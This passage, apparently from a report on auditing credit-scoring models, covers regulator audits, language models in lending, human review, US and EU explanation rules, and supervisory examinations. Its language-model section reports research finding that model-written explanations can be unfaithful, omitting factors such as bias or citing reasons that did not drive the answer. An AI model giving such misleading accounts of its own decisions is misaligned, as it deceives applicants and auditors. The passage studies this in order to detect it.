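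These reductions in testing depend on the lender being honest, since people can construct misleading explanations. If a lender answered every query from a model other than the one it actually uses, the auditor couldn't detect this from the answers, so the researchers suggest giving the real model to a trusted third party. If only the explanations are suspect, checking them can take more tests than they eliminate. Verifying an anchor to within one percentage point takes on the order of 10,000 tests, while testing random pairs would reveal a sensitivity of that size in a few hundred.

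*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (2024) proves that the fewer applicants each explanation covers, the more data an auditor needs to check whether the explanations are accurate. If each explanation covered only one applicant in 10,000, the invented lender's 40,000 applications would include only about four people the auditor could use to check it.

### An audit instead of a ban on complex models

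Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) argue in *Unpacking the Black Box* that it is usually a mistake to require lenders to use models simple enough to read. They model a regulator overseeing a lender whose aims differ somewhat from its own. The regulator can either require a simple model, which it can then control completely, or allow any model and audit a few features of it.

The audit fits a linear regression with a small number of inputs, say five, to the lender's scores. The regulator sees only the regression's coefficients and can require them to have certain values. The lender then builds whichever passing model suits it best.

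The theory assumes that the lender wants to minimize the average squared error of its predictions, can build any model it likes, and reports the coefficients truthfully. It also assumes that the regulator wants the scores to be as close as possible to its own ideal scores. The regulator is assumed to know as much about borrowers as the lender does, and to know how the lender's aims differ from its own, but to be unable to take in the whole model.

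Under these assumptions, the lender follows the regulator's wishes on everything the audit measures and its own on the rest:

lender's model = measured part, set by the regulator + remainder, chosen by the lender

Let L be the lender's ideal score for each applicant and R the regulator's. Let E(L − R) be the average squared error that remains after describing the difference between them as well as possible with the audit's few inputs, and E(R) the error that remains after describing R itself with the few inputs of a simple model. The regulator does better with a complex model and an audit if, and only if:

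E(L − R) < E(R)

An audit works better than a ban on complex models when the disagreement between lender and regulator is easier to summarize than the ideal model. If they disagree only about card use, an audit of card use removes the whole disagreement, while a five-input model would still lose accuracy. A ban works better if the disagreement is large and spread across many inputs, or if a simple model loses very little accuracy.

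Many explanation tools try to account for as much of a model's behavior as possible. The economists call these tools agnostic explainers. They recommend a targeted explainer, which concentrates on the inputs where the lender and the regulator disagree. In one of their examples, both sides agree about past defaults but disagree about home-equity credit lines. Having one is a good sign in normal times and a bad sign in a recession, and the regulator worries more about recessions than the lender does. A targeted audit would report on the credit line, while an agnostic audit would report on past defaults, because they account for more of the variation in scores, and the regulator would learn nothing useful.

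Blattner, Nelson and Spiess tested this on about 300,000 people who opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables for each. In the first test, the regulator wanted smaller differences between minority and other borrowers. The agnostic audit mostly used measures of past missed payments. The targeted one also used average card limits and whether people paid their cards off in full, which were more closely related to minority status. Gaps are in percentage points:

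| Model | Squared error | Gap in average predicted repayment | Gap in approval rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no audit | 0.0934 | 10.1 | 4.5 |
| Boosted trees, agnostic audit | 0.1025 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Boosted trees, targeted audit | 0.1031 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Five-input regression, chosen by lender | 0.1103 | 6.2 | 1.8 |
| Five-input regression, chosen by regulator | 0.1142 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

The targeted audit nearly eliminated the approval gap and produced a model that was more accurate than either simple regression. But the regulator's simple model had a slightly smaller gap in predicted repayment, which could matter if the lender uses the predictions to set interest rates.

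In the second test, the regulator cared about losses in a recession. The trees with a targeted audit had a squared error of 0.1555 in a recession, compared with 0.1752 for the regulator's simple model. The agnostic audit was nearly as good, at 0.1564. The test crudely assumed that 50,000 recently refused applicants would all default in a recession and all repay otherwise.

The results give lenders a serious argument for complex models, but the simple model used for comparison was weak. It had five inputs, while the home-equity scorecard that Bücker and colleagues built has sixteen and SCHUFA's scorecard has twelve. On the same data, a logistic regression that appears to use all 518 variables had an error of 0.0955 and an AUC of 0.863, compared with an AUC of 0.867 for boosted trees. It closed almost nine-tenths of the gap in error between the five-input model and the trees. Nobody could use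 518 rows by hand, but most of the gain in accuracy evidently came from more inputs rather than from trees. Even a regression on a single commercial credit score did better than the five-input model. The economists report that their conclusions held with ten and twenty inputs, which partly answers this objection, but they did not test a scorecard whose bands modelers had chosen by hand.

The audit also gives only average deductions, which can differ from an individual applicant's. If the regulator's regression included both card use and account age, with the same shares of applicants as before, it would show an average loss of 8 points for high card use and 12 for a new account. Both averages are correct, but B lost 40 points and D lost none. The rest of B's deduction is in the remainder, which the lender controls. A regulator can use such an audit to reduce disparities across a portfolio,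 but not to determine whether the lender should have refused B.

Auditors who can only test a model also have to know in advance where to look. A regulator who suspects that a lender takes too much risk, or approves too few minority applicants, can test for recession losses or disparities in approvals. But those tests would catch an unexpected fault, such as the scorecard row that gave 25 points for three missed payments, only if the chosen inputs happened to include missed payments.

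Blattner, Nelson and Spiess think regulators generally do worse by judging lenders on their results than by looking inside their models. A lender might turn down every risky borrower if it knew that high defaults would make it fail the audit, even when its model was sound and a recession had caused the defaults.

### Language models that decide or explain

A language model raises a more basic problem, because it may give different answers to the same input. US guidance on model risk leaves out generative AI, so banks have to design their own tests.

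The first test is to submit the same file repeatedly. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) includes an example in which a model chooses between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74% of its answers and the man in the other 26%. If a lender's software drew one answer at random from the same split, two runs of the same file would disagree 38% of the time. The lender can make reruns match much more often by setting the software to always choose the likelier answer, but a small change in the wording could still reverse a close decision.

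Auditors should therefore also submit the same facts in different words and in a different order. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) cites research from 2024 on how the order of the options affects language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The order of the facts in a credit file should not affect the decision. If an auditor reorders the facts in 59 randomly chosen files and no decision changes, the sampling formula gives 95% confidence that reordering in that way would change fewer than 5% of decisions. Any other reordering or rewording needs a new test. A scorecard doesn't need a reordering test because the sum of its four numbers is the same in any order.

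The reasons a language model writes out may have little to do with its decision, even though they make it look more readable than a set of trees. *A Removal Based Approach* distinguishes two faults: an incomplete explanation leaves out something that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites something that didn't. Suppose a language model refuses B and gives her short credit history as the reason. If the auditor changes her oldest account to 12 years and the model still refuses her, with a new reason, the first reason was probably unsound. If the model approves her when the auditor changes only her first name to a man's, the explanation was incomplete in a way that could be unlawful.

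*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) describes a way to do this systematically. A second language model changes one fact in the question while keeping the rest realistic, and a statistical model estimates how much each fact affected the answers. These estimates are then compared with the facts that the explanations imply were important. On questions designed to reveal social bias, some explanations hid its influence, and on medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had mattered. A lender's auditors could use the same method on loan files, though these questions did not involve credit decisions.

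Lenders may find it safer to leave the decision to a conventional model and use a language model only to explain it. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk Models?* (2026) tested whether language models could identify which inputs mattered most to a credit model. The language models' rankings generally agreed poorly with those from SHAP or a logistic regression, unless the researchers gave them those rankings. A language model can put a supplied ranking into clear sentences, but any errors in the ranking will remain.

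Writing the letter can also add errors. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) warns that a fluent reason with no basis in the figures may be more persuasive than the correct one. If SHAP divides B's lost points equally between card use and account age, a letter naming high card balances as the main reason is wrong, and an auditor can find the mistake by comparing the letter with the figures. A letter saying that high card balances took 20 points off her score would pass that comparison, but D could still read it and wonder why the same balances took nothing off D's score.

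## Having people review and explain individual decisions

Once B has a letter explaining why the lender refused her, she can dispute the decision, and someone at the lender has to look at her file again. Lenders also have people review some files before a decision takes effect. Both kinds of review are supposed to catch the model's mistakes, and a common argument for readable models is that they let reviewers do so.

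### What a reviewer does with one file

Suppose the invented lender has gone back to its original scorecard, and an underwriter reviews every application that scores from 110 to 119. B scores 110, so the underwriter sees her application, her bureau file, her points for each fact and the result of each policy rule.

The underwriter may find that a fact is wrong. B might send a card statement showing that she paid her balance down from 80% to 60% of her limit a week before she applied, a change the bureau had not yet recorded. If the lender accepts this evidence, the underwriter replaces the old figure, B's score rises to 130, and she gets the loan under the ordinary rule. The underwriter could instead keep the recorded facts and override the refusal because of something the scorecard doesn't count, such as B's savings.

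The lender should record corrections and overrides as different actions, because an auditor checks a correction against the card statement and an override against how officers treated other applicants with savings. The record of a correction needs to include the old value, the new value, the document supporting the change, the date and the underwriter's name.

An underwriter who confirms a refusal also needs to record what they checked. If the file contains only the words "reviewed, refusal confirmed", an auditor can't tell whether the review took twenty minutes or five seconds. A note that the underwriter compared the card balance with a recent statement gives the auditor something to check.

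When B complains about a refusal, a different person with the authority to reverse the decision should review the file. The reviewer also has to distinguish mistakes in the decision from changes that happened after it. If B paid down her card after the lender refused her, the refusal was correct and she should apply again.

If the lender uses several hundred decision trees, a reviewer can still correct facts by entering the right figure and rerunning the software, but explaining to B why she was refused is different.

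### Deriving the reasons from the scorecard

B scored 110 of a possible 200 points. She lost 40 on card use, 30 on the age of her oldest account and 20 on debt payments. The lender could list the reasons in that order. It could instead compare her with applicants near the cut-off or with all applicants, since Regulation B's official interpretation describes both comparisons.

Suppose applicants who score 120 or 125 average 45 points for missed payments, 27 for card use, 22 for account age and 28 for debt payments. For all applicants, the averages are 45, 35, 30 and 35. B's shortfalls are then:

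| Fact | B's points | Below the maximum | Below the average near the cut-off | Below the average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 60 | 0 | – | – |
| Card use | 10 | 40 | 17 | 25 |
| Oldest account | 10 | 30 | 12 | 20 |
| Debt payments | 30 | 20 | – | 5 |

All three methods rank card use first and account age second. They differ on debt payments, where B did slightly better than people who barely qualified. An auditor who knows which method the lender chose can recalculate the reasons for every refusal and compare them with the letters.

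The scorecard also shows what would have changed the decision. If B used 70% of her limit or less, she would earn 30 points for card use instead of 10, for a total of 130. If her limit is $5,000 and she owes $4,000, she would have to pay off $500 to reach that level. She would also qualify with 125 points once her oldest account is three years old, or with 130 if her debt payments fell below 20% of her income.

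The main reason for a refusal isn't always the easiest one to fix. Someone refused mainly for a short credit history may have to wait a year for it to lengthen, but may be able to qualify next month by paying down a card. A lender that wants to help should explain both the main reason and the easiest remedy, and warn that its scorecard or the rest of the applicant's credit file could change before the next application.

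### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Regulation B, published on the CFPB's website, gives a US lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it can include the reasons in the notice or tell the applicant how to get them. An applicant who has to ask for the reasons has 60 days to do so, and the lender then has 30 days to answer.

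The reasons must be specific, and a lender can't simply tell B that she failed to reach a qualifying score. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender may not leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant would find it odd. The Bureau's example is the age of the applicant's car. The Bureau sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

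When a person and a scorecard both play a part, the reasons have to come from the part that the applicant failed:

| What happened | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|
| The software refused B on her score | The facts on the scorecard |
| A passed with 120 points, but an officer refused A because A's employer was about to close | The facts the officer reviewed |
| B's score fell in the review band, and an underwriter refused her | Both the scorecard and the underwriter's review |
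| A policy rule refused someone automatically because of a bankruptcy | The bankruptcy |

An auditor can check whether the reason in a refusal letter matches the officer's actual reason. If an officer refused an applicant because of the applicant's employer but the letter gives high card balances as the reason, the letter is wrong, even if the software accurately ranked the points the applicant lost.

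Mistakes can be hard to spot under this requirement because the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" rather than "too short a period of residence". B's letter could lawfully list only "card balances compared with limits" and "length of credit history", without telling her that the lender had used a figure of 80% or that 70% would have been enough.

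The CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), known as Circular 2022-03, took the position that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for adverse decisions even if their models are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender may not use a complex algorithm if doing so means it can't give such reasons. In a footnote, the CFPB added that explanation tools only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may be impossible for less interpretable models.

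The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2023) dealt with lenders that use complex models and pick reasons from the sample forms in Regulation B. The regulation's appendix already warns lenders not to tick the closest item on a form when it isn't the factor they used.

The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of other documents, and described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The Bureau explained that it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce the burden on companies. NCLC (2025) points out that the notice does not dispute the content of any of the documents. As of April 2, 2026, Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* still listed both circulars as withdrawn.

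In *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, Liput (2026) writes that the Bureau issued Circular 2026-03 on May 5, and that it largely repeats the message of the 2022 circular. Liput runs a company that sells risk management tools to mortgage lenders. A lender should find the official text before relying on his column.

Regulation B still requires lenders to give specific reasons, regardless of these circulars, and the changes that Greenberg Traurig lists for July 2026 concern disparate impact, discouragement and special lending programs. A lender with an opaque model still has to send accurate reasons, but now has less guidance on what counts as accurate. The loss of guidance matters because good explanation tools can give different reasons for the same refusal.

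### Explanations and human intervention in the European Union

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and those made with the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on either of these exceptions must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

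In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for a bank to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on each refusal. SCHUFA had argued that it only calculated scores and that the banks made the decisions. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to National Law Review, the Court left it to the German court to determine whether German law contained a valid exception.

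The ruling depends on how lenders use credit scores in practice. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, emphasizes the German court's finding that a low SCHUFA score led to refusal "in almost all cases". If a bank's staff reversed only three of 1,000 such refusals, the bank would have trouble arguing that its staff made the decisions. Reversing 200 would be better evidence that they did, but wouldn't show that they reversed the right ones.

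Austria's data protection authority took a similar approach to the credit bureau KSV1870 in September 2025. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, an energy supplier had rejected a customer solely because of the bureau's automated assessment. The authority ruled that the bureau had made a prohibited automated decision by calculating and transmitting the risk indicators.

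The CJEU addressed explanations in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, the case in which Dun & Bradstreet Austria had invoked trade secrets. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that the contract cost only €10 a month. According to the CJEU's press release, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm isn't enough, but it may be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different data would have changed the result.

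B's lender could meet that standard in two sentences by telling her that it recorded her card use as 80% of her limit, and that 70% would have led to approval. A lender whose model uses several hundred decision trees could find the same kind of answer by changing the applicant's data and rerunning the software. It would find it harder to describe the principles it applied, because a change that would get B approved may not help someone with an older account.

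German regulators have fined companies that failed to give such explanations. In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection authority announced a €492,000 fine against a financial company that had automatically refused credit card applications. The GDPR Enforcement Tracker, a database of fines, records that the applicants had good credit scores. When they asked for reasons, the company sent boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. Berlin's authority had earlier fined a bank €300,000 over an unexplained credit card refusal, according to the IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*.

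A new consumer credit law covers more lending decisions than Article 22. Under Article 18 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a consumer can ask for human intervention whenever the creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person made the final decision. The consumer can then get a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic, give their own point of view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. B would have these rights even if an underwriter had refused her after looking at her score.

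According to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023), member states had until November 20, 2025 to write the directive into national law, and it applies from November 20, 2026. It includes small loans and "buy now, pay later" products, but not home purchase loans or most credit above €100,000. A directive works mainly through national law, so the details depend on the country. At the end of October 2025, three weeks before the first deadline, Damar-Blanken and Yücedağ (2026) still had to base their analysis of German law in *Automated Credit Advice for Retail Customers* on a government draft.

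### Whether reviewers notice mistakes

These rights are based on the assumption that human review will improve the decision. The EU's Joint Research Centre tested this with professionals from banking and human resources. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first had 528 people in Italy and Germany act as applicants. As borrowers, they each received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30, which an investment turned into 300. They chose how much, if any, to return to the lender, and returned 108 on average. As job applicants, they had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could.

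The researchers then trained models to predict how applicants would do. A "generic" model used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and a "fair" model used the same information except gender and nationality. In the lending task, the generic model was right 91.7% of the time and the fair one 84.5%. The researchers had no separate test data and warn that these figures may be too high.

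Next, 1,411 professionals each made twelve choices between two applicants. 460 of the professionals worked without advice, 474 had the fair model and 477 had the generic one. They earned more if the borrowers they chose returned more money or the workers they chose completed more sums. Both groups with a model saw a grade for each fact about each applicant, so a user of the generic model might see two pluses next to "male" and two minuses next to "female". The researchers also told these users that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

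Despite the warning and the visible grades, people were as likely to follow the generic model's advice as the fair model's. Without advice, the professionals had favored women over men. That preference disappeared with the fair model, but with the generic model they favored men. Users of the generic model also favored Germans over Italians, and the fair model did not remove the nationality bias.

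These professionals often went against the software's advice. When one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following either model. They followed the advice too little to profit from it, but a discriminatory model still changed whom they favored. Their own preferences for one gender or nationality influenced their choices about as much with a model as without one.

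The experiment is a hard test of human review in one way, because the generic model's discrimination was profitable, so participants who ignored the gender grade could expect to earn less. Real loan officers may face a similar conflict, though, and the 13 participants interviewed afterward tended to put their employer's interests above their own views of fairness. Everyone with a model saw explanations, so the results can't show whether the explanations helped. The explanations also came from LIME, applied to a model made of many trees, so nobody saw a complete rule like a scorecard.

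There is still little other evidence of this kind. Kaya and Bogers (2026), who study recruitment in Denmark, write that few researchers have compared the fairness of decisions made by people, by AI and by the two together.

In experiments with 3,800 people, published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her co-authors directly varied how readable a model was. Participants used the model to help them estimate the prices of New York apartments. It used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and some participants saw the weight it gave each fact while others saw only its predictions. Because the predictions were the same either way, any difference in behavior came from what people could see.

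People who could see the weights of a model that used only two facts about each apartment were best at working out what it would predict for another apartment. But they followed its predictions no more closely than other participants did. For an unusual apartment, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, the model's price was much too high, and people who could see the weights were less likely to correct it. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted them. When they pointed out the unusual facts to participants in a later experiment, this disadvantage disappeared.

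The participants were not professionals, and they judged apartments rather than loans, but the result is what might be expected of a readable model. Readability helped people predict the model's output for a new case, which is what an auditor does when re-applying a rule. But noticing that the output is wrong requires knowledge from outside the model. A person can follow every step of a calculation without asking whether an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom is worth much.

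The faulty scorecard row from the validation example shows how this could happen at the invented lender. It gave 25 points for three or more missed payments and none for one or two. An underwriter reviewing someone with three missed payments would see 25 points in the file, which doesn't look strange by itself. Underwriters would be more likely to notice the fault if their screens showed the points for every band, as the validator's table did.

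### What officers do with discretion

Loan officers can also undermine a sound model by changing the figures they enter. Tobias Berg, Manju Puri and Jörg Rocholl studied a bank that based its lending decisions only on hard information and a cut-off, but paid loan officers according to how much they lent. When an application failed, officers often entered it again with different figures until it passed. Loans with more attempts were more likely to default, which suggests that many of the changes were manipulation rather than corrections.

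A readable scorecard could make it easier for an officer to change figures so that an application passes. An officer who knows the bands can see that changing applicant B's card use from 71% to 70% adds 20 points. But officers can also find such changes in an opaque model by trial and error. The lender can discourage both methods by storing every attempt, not just the successful one, with the evidence for each changed figure. An auditor can then look for applications that passed on the third or fourth try.

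Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied overrides at 15 companies that had introduced a test for job applicants. Managers who more often hired against the test's recommendations ended up with workers who left sooner. The managers may have been right in some cases, but on average their exceptions seem to have made results worse. The finding is about how long workers stayed, which is easier to measure than the quality of their work, so it doesn't settle whether the managers had good reasons.

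There is a reasonable case for keeping some discretion. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgment is indispensable in ambiguous cases. For example, an officer may know that an applicant has just signed a permanent job contract, which the scorecard doesn't include. Professionals interviewed by the Joint Research Centre also thought their main contribution was assessing a person's particular situation. They asked for clearer guidance on when to override, and complained that they rarely learned whether earlier decisions had turned out well.

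### Review designs that do better

The lender can start by having a second program check every score against the written scorecard, so that reviewers do not have to check the arithmetic. The underwriter can then concentrate on whether the data are right and whether the rule leaves out an important fact. With an opaque model, an underwriter who suspects that the score is wrong has only a general impression to weigh against it.

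Having reviewers form a view before they see the model's also helps. In a 2021 study by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 199 people answered questions about nutrition with help from an AI system. Those who had to decide first, wait, or ask for advice followed wrong advice less often than those who immediately got advice with an explanation. Participants also tended to dislike the designs that helped them most. A lender could ask underwriters to read the bureau file and write down their concerns before the score appears, though it should expect complaints about the extra time.

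Warnings should be specific enough that an underwriter knows what to ask for. For example, "the bureau's card balance is 45 days old" is more useful than "check this file carefully." A similar approach worked for the unusual apartments. The lender can generate such warnings from its data without reading the model, but only for problems someone has thought of in advance.

The lender can estimate how many mistakes its reviewers miss by adding files with known mistakes to their work. Suppose its underwriters review 300 refusals in a month, and the audit team slips in 20 invented files with wrong account ages or incomes. The underwriters catch eight of the 20, or 40%, and find six mistakes in the real files. If real mistakes are as easy to catch as the planted ones, the real files probably contained about 15, of which the underwriters missed about nine.

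That estimate is rough. With only 20 planted files, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%, so the number of missed mistakes could be as low as three or as high as 25. But even a rough figure is more useful than the share of refusals that reviewers confirm. A reviewer might confirm 99% of refusals out of carelessness or because the refusals are correct, and planting mistakes can show which. The results also give reviewers the feedback that the professionals in the interviews wanted.

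Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that people should override a model based on things only people can judge, and that lenders should review overrides for bias. Under this approach, an officer at the invented lender couldn't cite B's clean payment record as a reason to approve her, since the scorecard has already given her 60 points for it. The officer could cite her new job contract, if the lender counts such contracts for everyone.

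Applicants may be the best reviewers of their own data, because they know the facts. Applicant A lost 15 points and was denied a loan because the lender's software read the age of the newest account instead of the oldest. A letter citing only "length of credit history" would give A no reason to suspect an error, but adding "age of your oldest account: one year" would, because A has had an account for five years. US law doesn't require lenders to include this figure, but they can with any model whose inputs they store. Some applicants won't read the letter closely, and those who got a loan because of an error have no reason to report it, so the lender has to find those cases itself.

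## Answering an external supervisor

When a lender doesn't look for its own wrong decisions, a supervisor may. In each supervisory cycle, the OCC's examiners assess every bank's risk of discrimination, and its economists analyze lending data to help decide which banks need a full fair lending examination. Examiners then request records, test the decisions and ask the bank to explain anything that looks wrong. If they find violations, the bank may have to review old applications to work out who should have got a loan.

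### The request and the tests

Examiners generally ask for information 30 to 45 days before they start. The OCC's sample letter names the loan product, the period and the group of applicants they will focus on. Suppose the invented lender gets such a letter about possible discrimination against women in personal loans. It has to send its lending policies with every change during the period, a description of its scoring system, the date of the last independent validation, records of overrides, complaints, staff pay plans and data on individual applications. The examiners also ask about fair lending audits that the lender planned but didn't complete.

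The OCC holds that a scorecard's variables are not proprietary but that their weights may be. If a bank or its vendor withholds information as proprietary, examiners consult the agency's lawyers. Examiners could therefore know that a lender scores account age without knowing how many points it is worth.

The lender can shorten the examination by sharing its own checks. If its audit team has already compared similar applicants, the examiners don't need to repeat that work if they find it reliable. The lender may keep some self-tests private, specifically those that create new information, such as sending testers to ask about loans.

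Examiners compare files by hand or, if there are enough applications, use statistical models. When a scoring model alone makes the decisions, the OCC doesn't treat two applicants as comparable if they differ in the facts the model scores. This applies only if the model is lawful and staff handled both applicants' data alike. Different results are acceptable if they are "commensurate with the difference in attributes".

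An examiner can see from the invented lender's scorecard that one extra year of account age is worth at most 15 points, and can judge whether that difference explains a refusal. With an opaque model, nobody can say whether a difference was large enough to justify the result.

### The explanation and the findings

Suppose examiners ask why the lender refused a woman with the same facts as applicant A, who scored exactly 120 on the written scorecard. The lender traces the refusal to the code that read the wrong account age. The OCC accepts an inadvertent error as an explanation if the facts show that it happened. The lender can show the faulty code, the 15 missing points and the men who lost loans for the same reason. If a lender can say only that something must have gone wrong, it has to show that discrimination would be inconsistent with the rest of its conduct.

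A lender may also say that its standards changed during the year. It must then produce applications from before and after the change to show that it applied each version equally to men and women. If it proves instead that its officers were inconsistent with men and women alike, examiners find no violation but warn that its controls may be inadequate.

At the end, examiners rate the amount of fair lending risk and the quality of the bank's controls, and ask managers to commit to any corrections. If the OCC has reason to believe a bank has engaged in a pattern or practice of discrimination, it must refer the matter to the Department of Justice. For home loans, a violation found by comparing just two files can be enough for a referral.

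### Finding the people who should have got a loan

Under a 1994 policy statement by several federal agencies, which the OCC reprints in its booklet, supervisors may require a bank to identify customers who may have suffered discrimination, offer credit to those it improperly refused, and compensate customers for their losses. Civil penalties are separate and go to the US Treasury. A bank that finds and corrects violations through its own tests can expect milder treatment.

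The losses include the extra cost of borrowing elsewhere. Suppose the lender wrongly refused a woman it would have charged 12% interest, and she borrowed $10,000 for three years from another lender at 18%. She paid about $362 a month instead of $332, or about $1,060 more in total. If the lender sets its rates by score, it needs to know her correct score, not just that she should have passed, to calculate this loss.

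Some past decisions followed no rule that anyone could apply again. Suppose officers had approved 28 of the 40 male customers who scored from 110 to 119, but none of the 12 female customers. If they had approved women at the same rate as men, they would have approved about eight. Nobody can say which eight, because the officers never wrote down why they approved one customer and refused another. The supervisor could have the lender offer loans to all 12, which is fair to the women but becomes expensive when there are thousands of them.

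A lender with an opaque model can correct mistakes in its data preparation by rerunning old applications through the repaired code. It can't correct a fault in the model's own rule this way, because it has no correct rule to run.

Suppose the invented lender had added a fifth row to its scorecard, with 20 points for attending a college whose former students rarely default on their loans, 10 for an average college and none for one with many defaults. Its cut-off was 135. A state supervisor finds that the row unlawfully disadvantages Black applicants, and orders the lender to review its 7,000 refusals. The lender could give everyone the full 20 points, or the 12 points that applicants received on average:

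| Points received for college | Refused | Approved if everyone gets 20 | Approved if everyone gets at least 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2,500 | 310 | 0 |
| 0 | 1,500 | 420 | 230 |
| **Total** | **7,000** | **730** | **230** |

The lender will prefer the shorter list and argue that it would never have given every applicant 20 extra points. The supervisor may prefer the longer one. Even with a readable scorecard, someone has to decide what the correct rule would have been. But both sides can see the number they are arguing about, and each choice produces a definite list of people.

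If the lender's model consists of several hundred decision trees, the lender can remove the college input and retrain it. Suppose it does this twice with different random settings and gets two equally accurate models. One would approve 700 of the refused applicants and the other 680, but only 400 people are on both lists. Some of the people on only one list would get a loan because of chance differences in training unrelated to their college.

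The lender could instead keep the old trees and enter the best college value for everyone. That gives a single list and may be the best remedy available. However, the trees may also have learned part of the pattern from related inputs, such as home address, in which case they would keep applying that part of the penalty. A scorecard can have the same problem, but a reviewer can check its four remaining rows for it.

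### What examinations change inside banks

Banks prepare for examinations long before an examiner arrives. In 35 interviews, Black and colleagues found that examinations drove most fair lending work and private lawsuits mattered less. One lawyer said the bank documented its searches for less discriminatory models mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination.

Banks' fair lending tests varied widely. Some used measures such as the adverse impact ratio to compare approval rates between groups. At one institution, staff compared a model's predicted default rates for Black and white borrowers with those groups' past default rates, and considered the risk low if the model didn't widen the gap between the groups. Another institution often didn't statistically test conventional models that used ordinary credit data. A statement that a model passed its fair lending test therefore means little without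 a description of the test.

The searches for alternatives varied just as much. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few described building thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those within 1–2% of the best performance. A former regulator said several companies would accept no loss of performance. Two interviewees found this inconsistent, since banks tolerate some decline in a model's accuracy before they retrain it.

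Many banks also kept the people who build models apart from those who test them for bias. They feared that modelers who saw data on race might use it or be accused of using it. As a result, modelers sometimes had to change a model without seeing the analysis that would have shown them how. Interviewees said this slowed repairs, especially for complex models. With a scorecard, a tester could at least ask the modelers to reconsider the account-age row without revealing anyone's race.

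One bank gave its modelers a tool that estimated bias without showing them the underlying data. The bank limited the number of runs because someone who ran the tool 150 times might be able to infer the demographic information.

The researchers interviewed nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators, and interviewees may have described their employers' programs too favorably. The interviews also took place before federal agencies retreated from disparate impact. If banks did this work because of examinations, some may now be doing less of it.

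### The Apple Card investigation

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. An Apple co-founder described a similar difference. Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions, reviewed both couples' files and within days raised the women's limits to match their husbands'.

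*Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) describes how the New York State Department of Financial Services reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed complainants and used regression to analyze nearly 400,000 New York applications. The department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no violation of fair lending law.

The department also asked the bank to explain its decision on each person who had complained to the department of discrimination. For every decision, the bank identified the factors behind it, such as income, debts, missed payments and use of existing credit. The decisions appeared consistent with the bank's policy. Spouses who shared bank accounts often had different credit histories, for example because only one of them was named on the mortgage.

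This is good evidence that a bank with what the department calls a complex underwriting model can explain individual decisions when a supervisor asks. But a list of factors doesn't let anyone calculate what limit the next applicant should get, and the department doesn't say that it worked out the complainants' limits independently. The two early increases settled two complaints, but the department describes no general rule behind them that the bank could have applied to other customers.

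The department found no discrimination, but it did find poor customer service and too little transparency. Customer service staff couldn't explain credit limits to the people who complained, and the bank made customers wait six months before they could appeal. The bank dropped the waiting period in November 2019. Later, the bank and Apple began telling some refused applicants which steps would lead to approval. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled in that program and nearly 5,000 had been approved.

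### Earnest's scorecard and its missing reasons

Massachusetts reached a different result with Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans. The state's attorney general, who enforces consumer protection law, announced a $2.5 million settlement on July 10, 2025, in *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*. The attorney general's *Assurance of Discontinuance* contains the allegations and the terms. Earnest denies the allegations and did not admit any violation.

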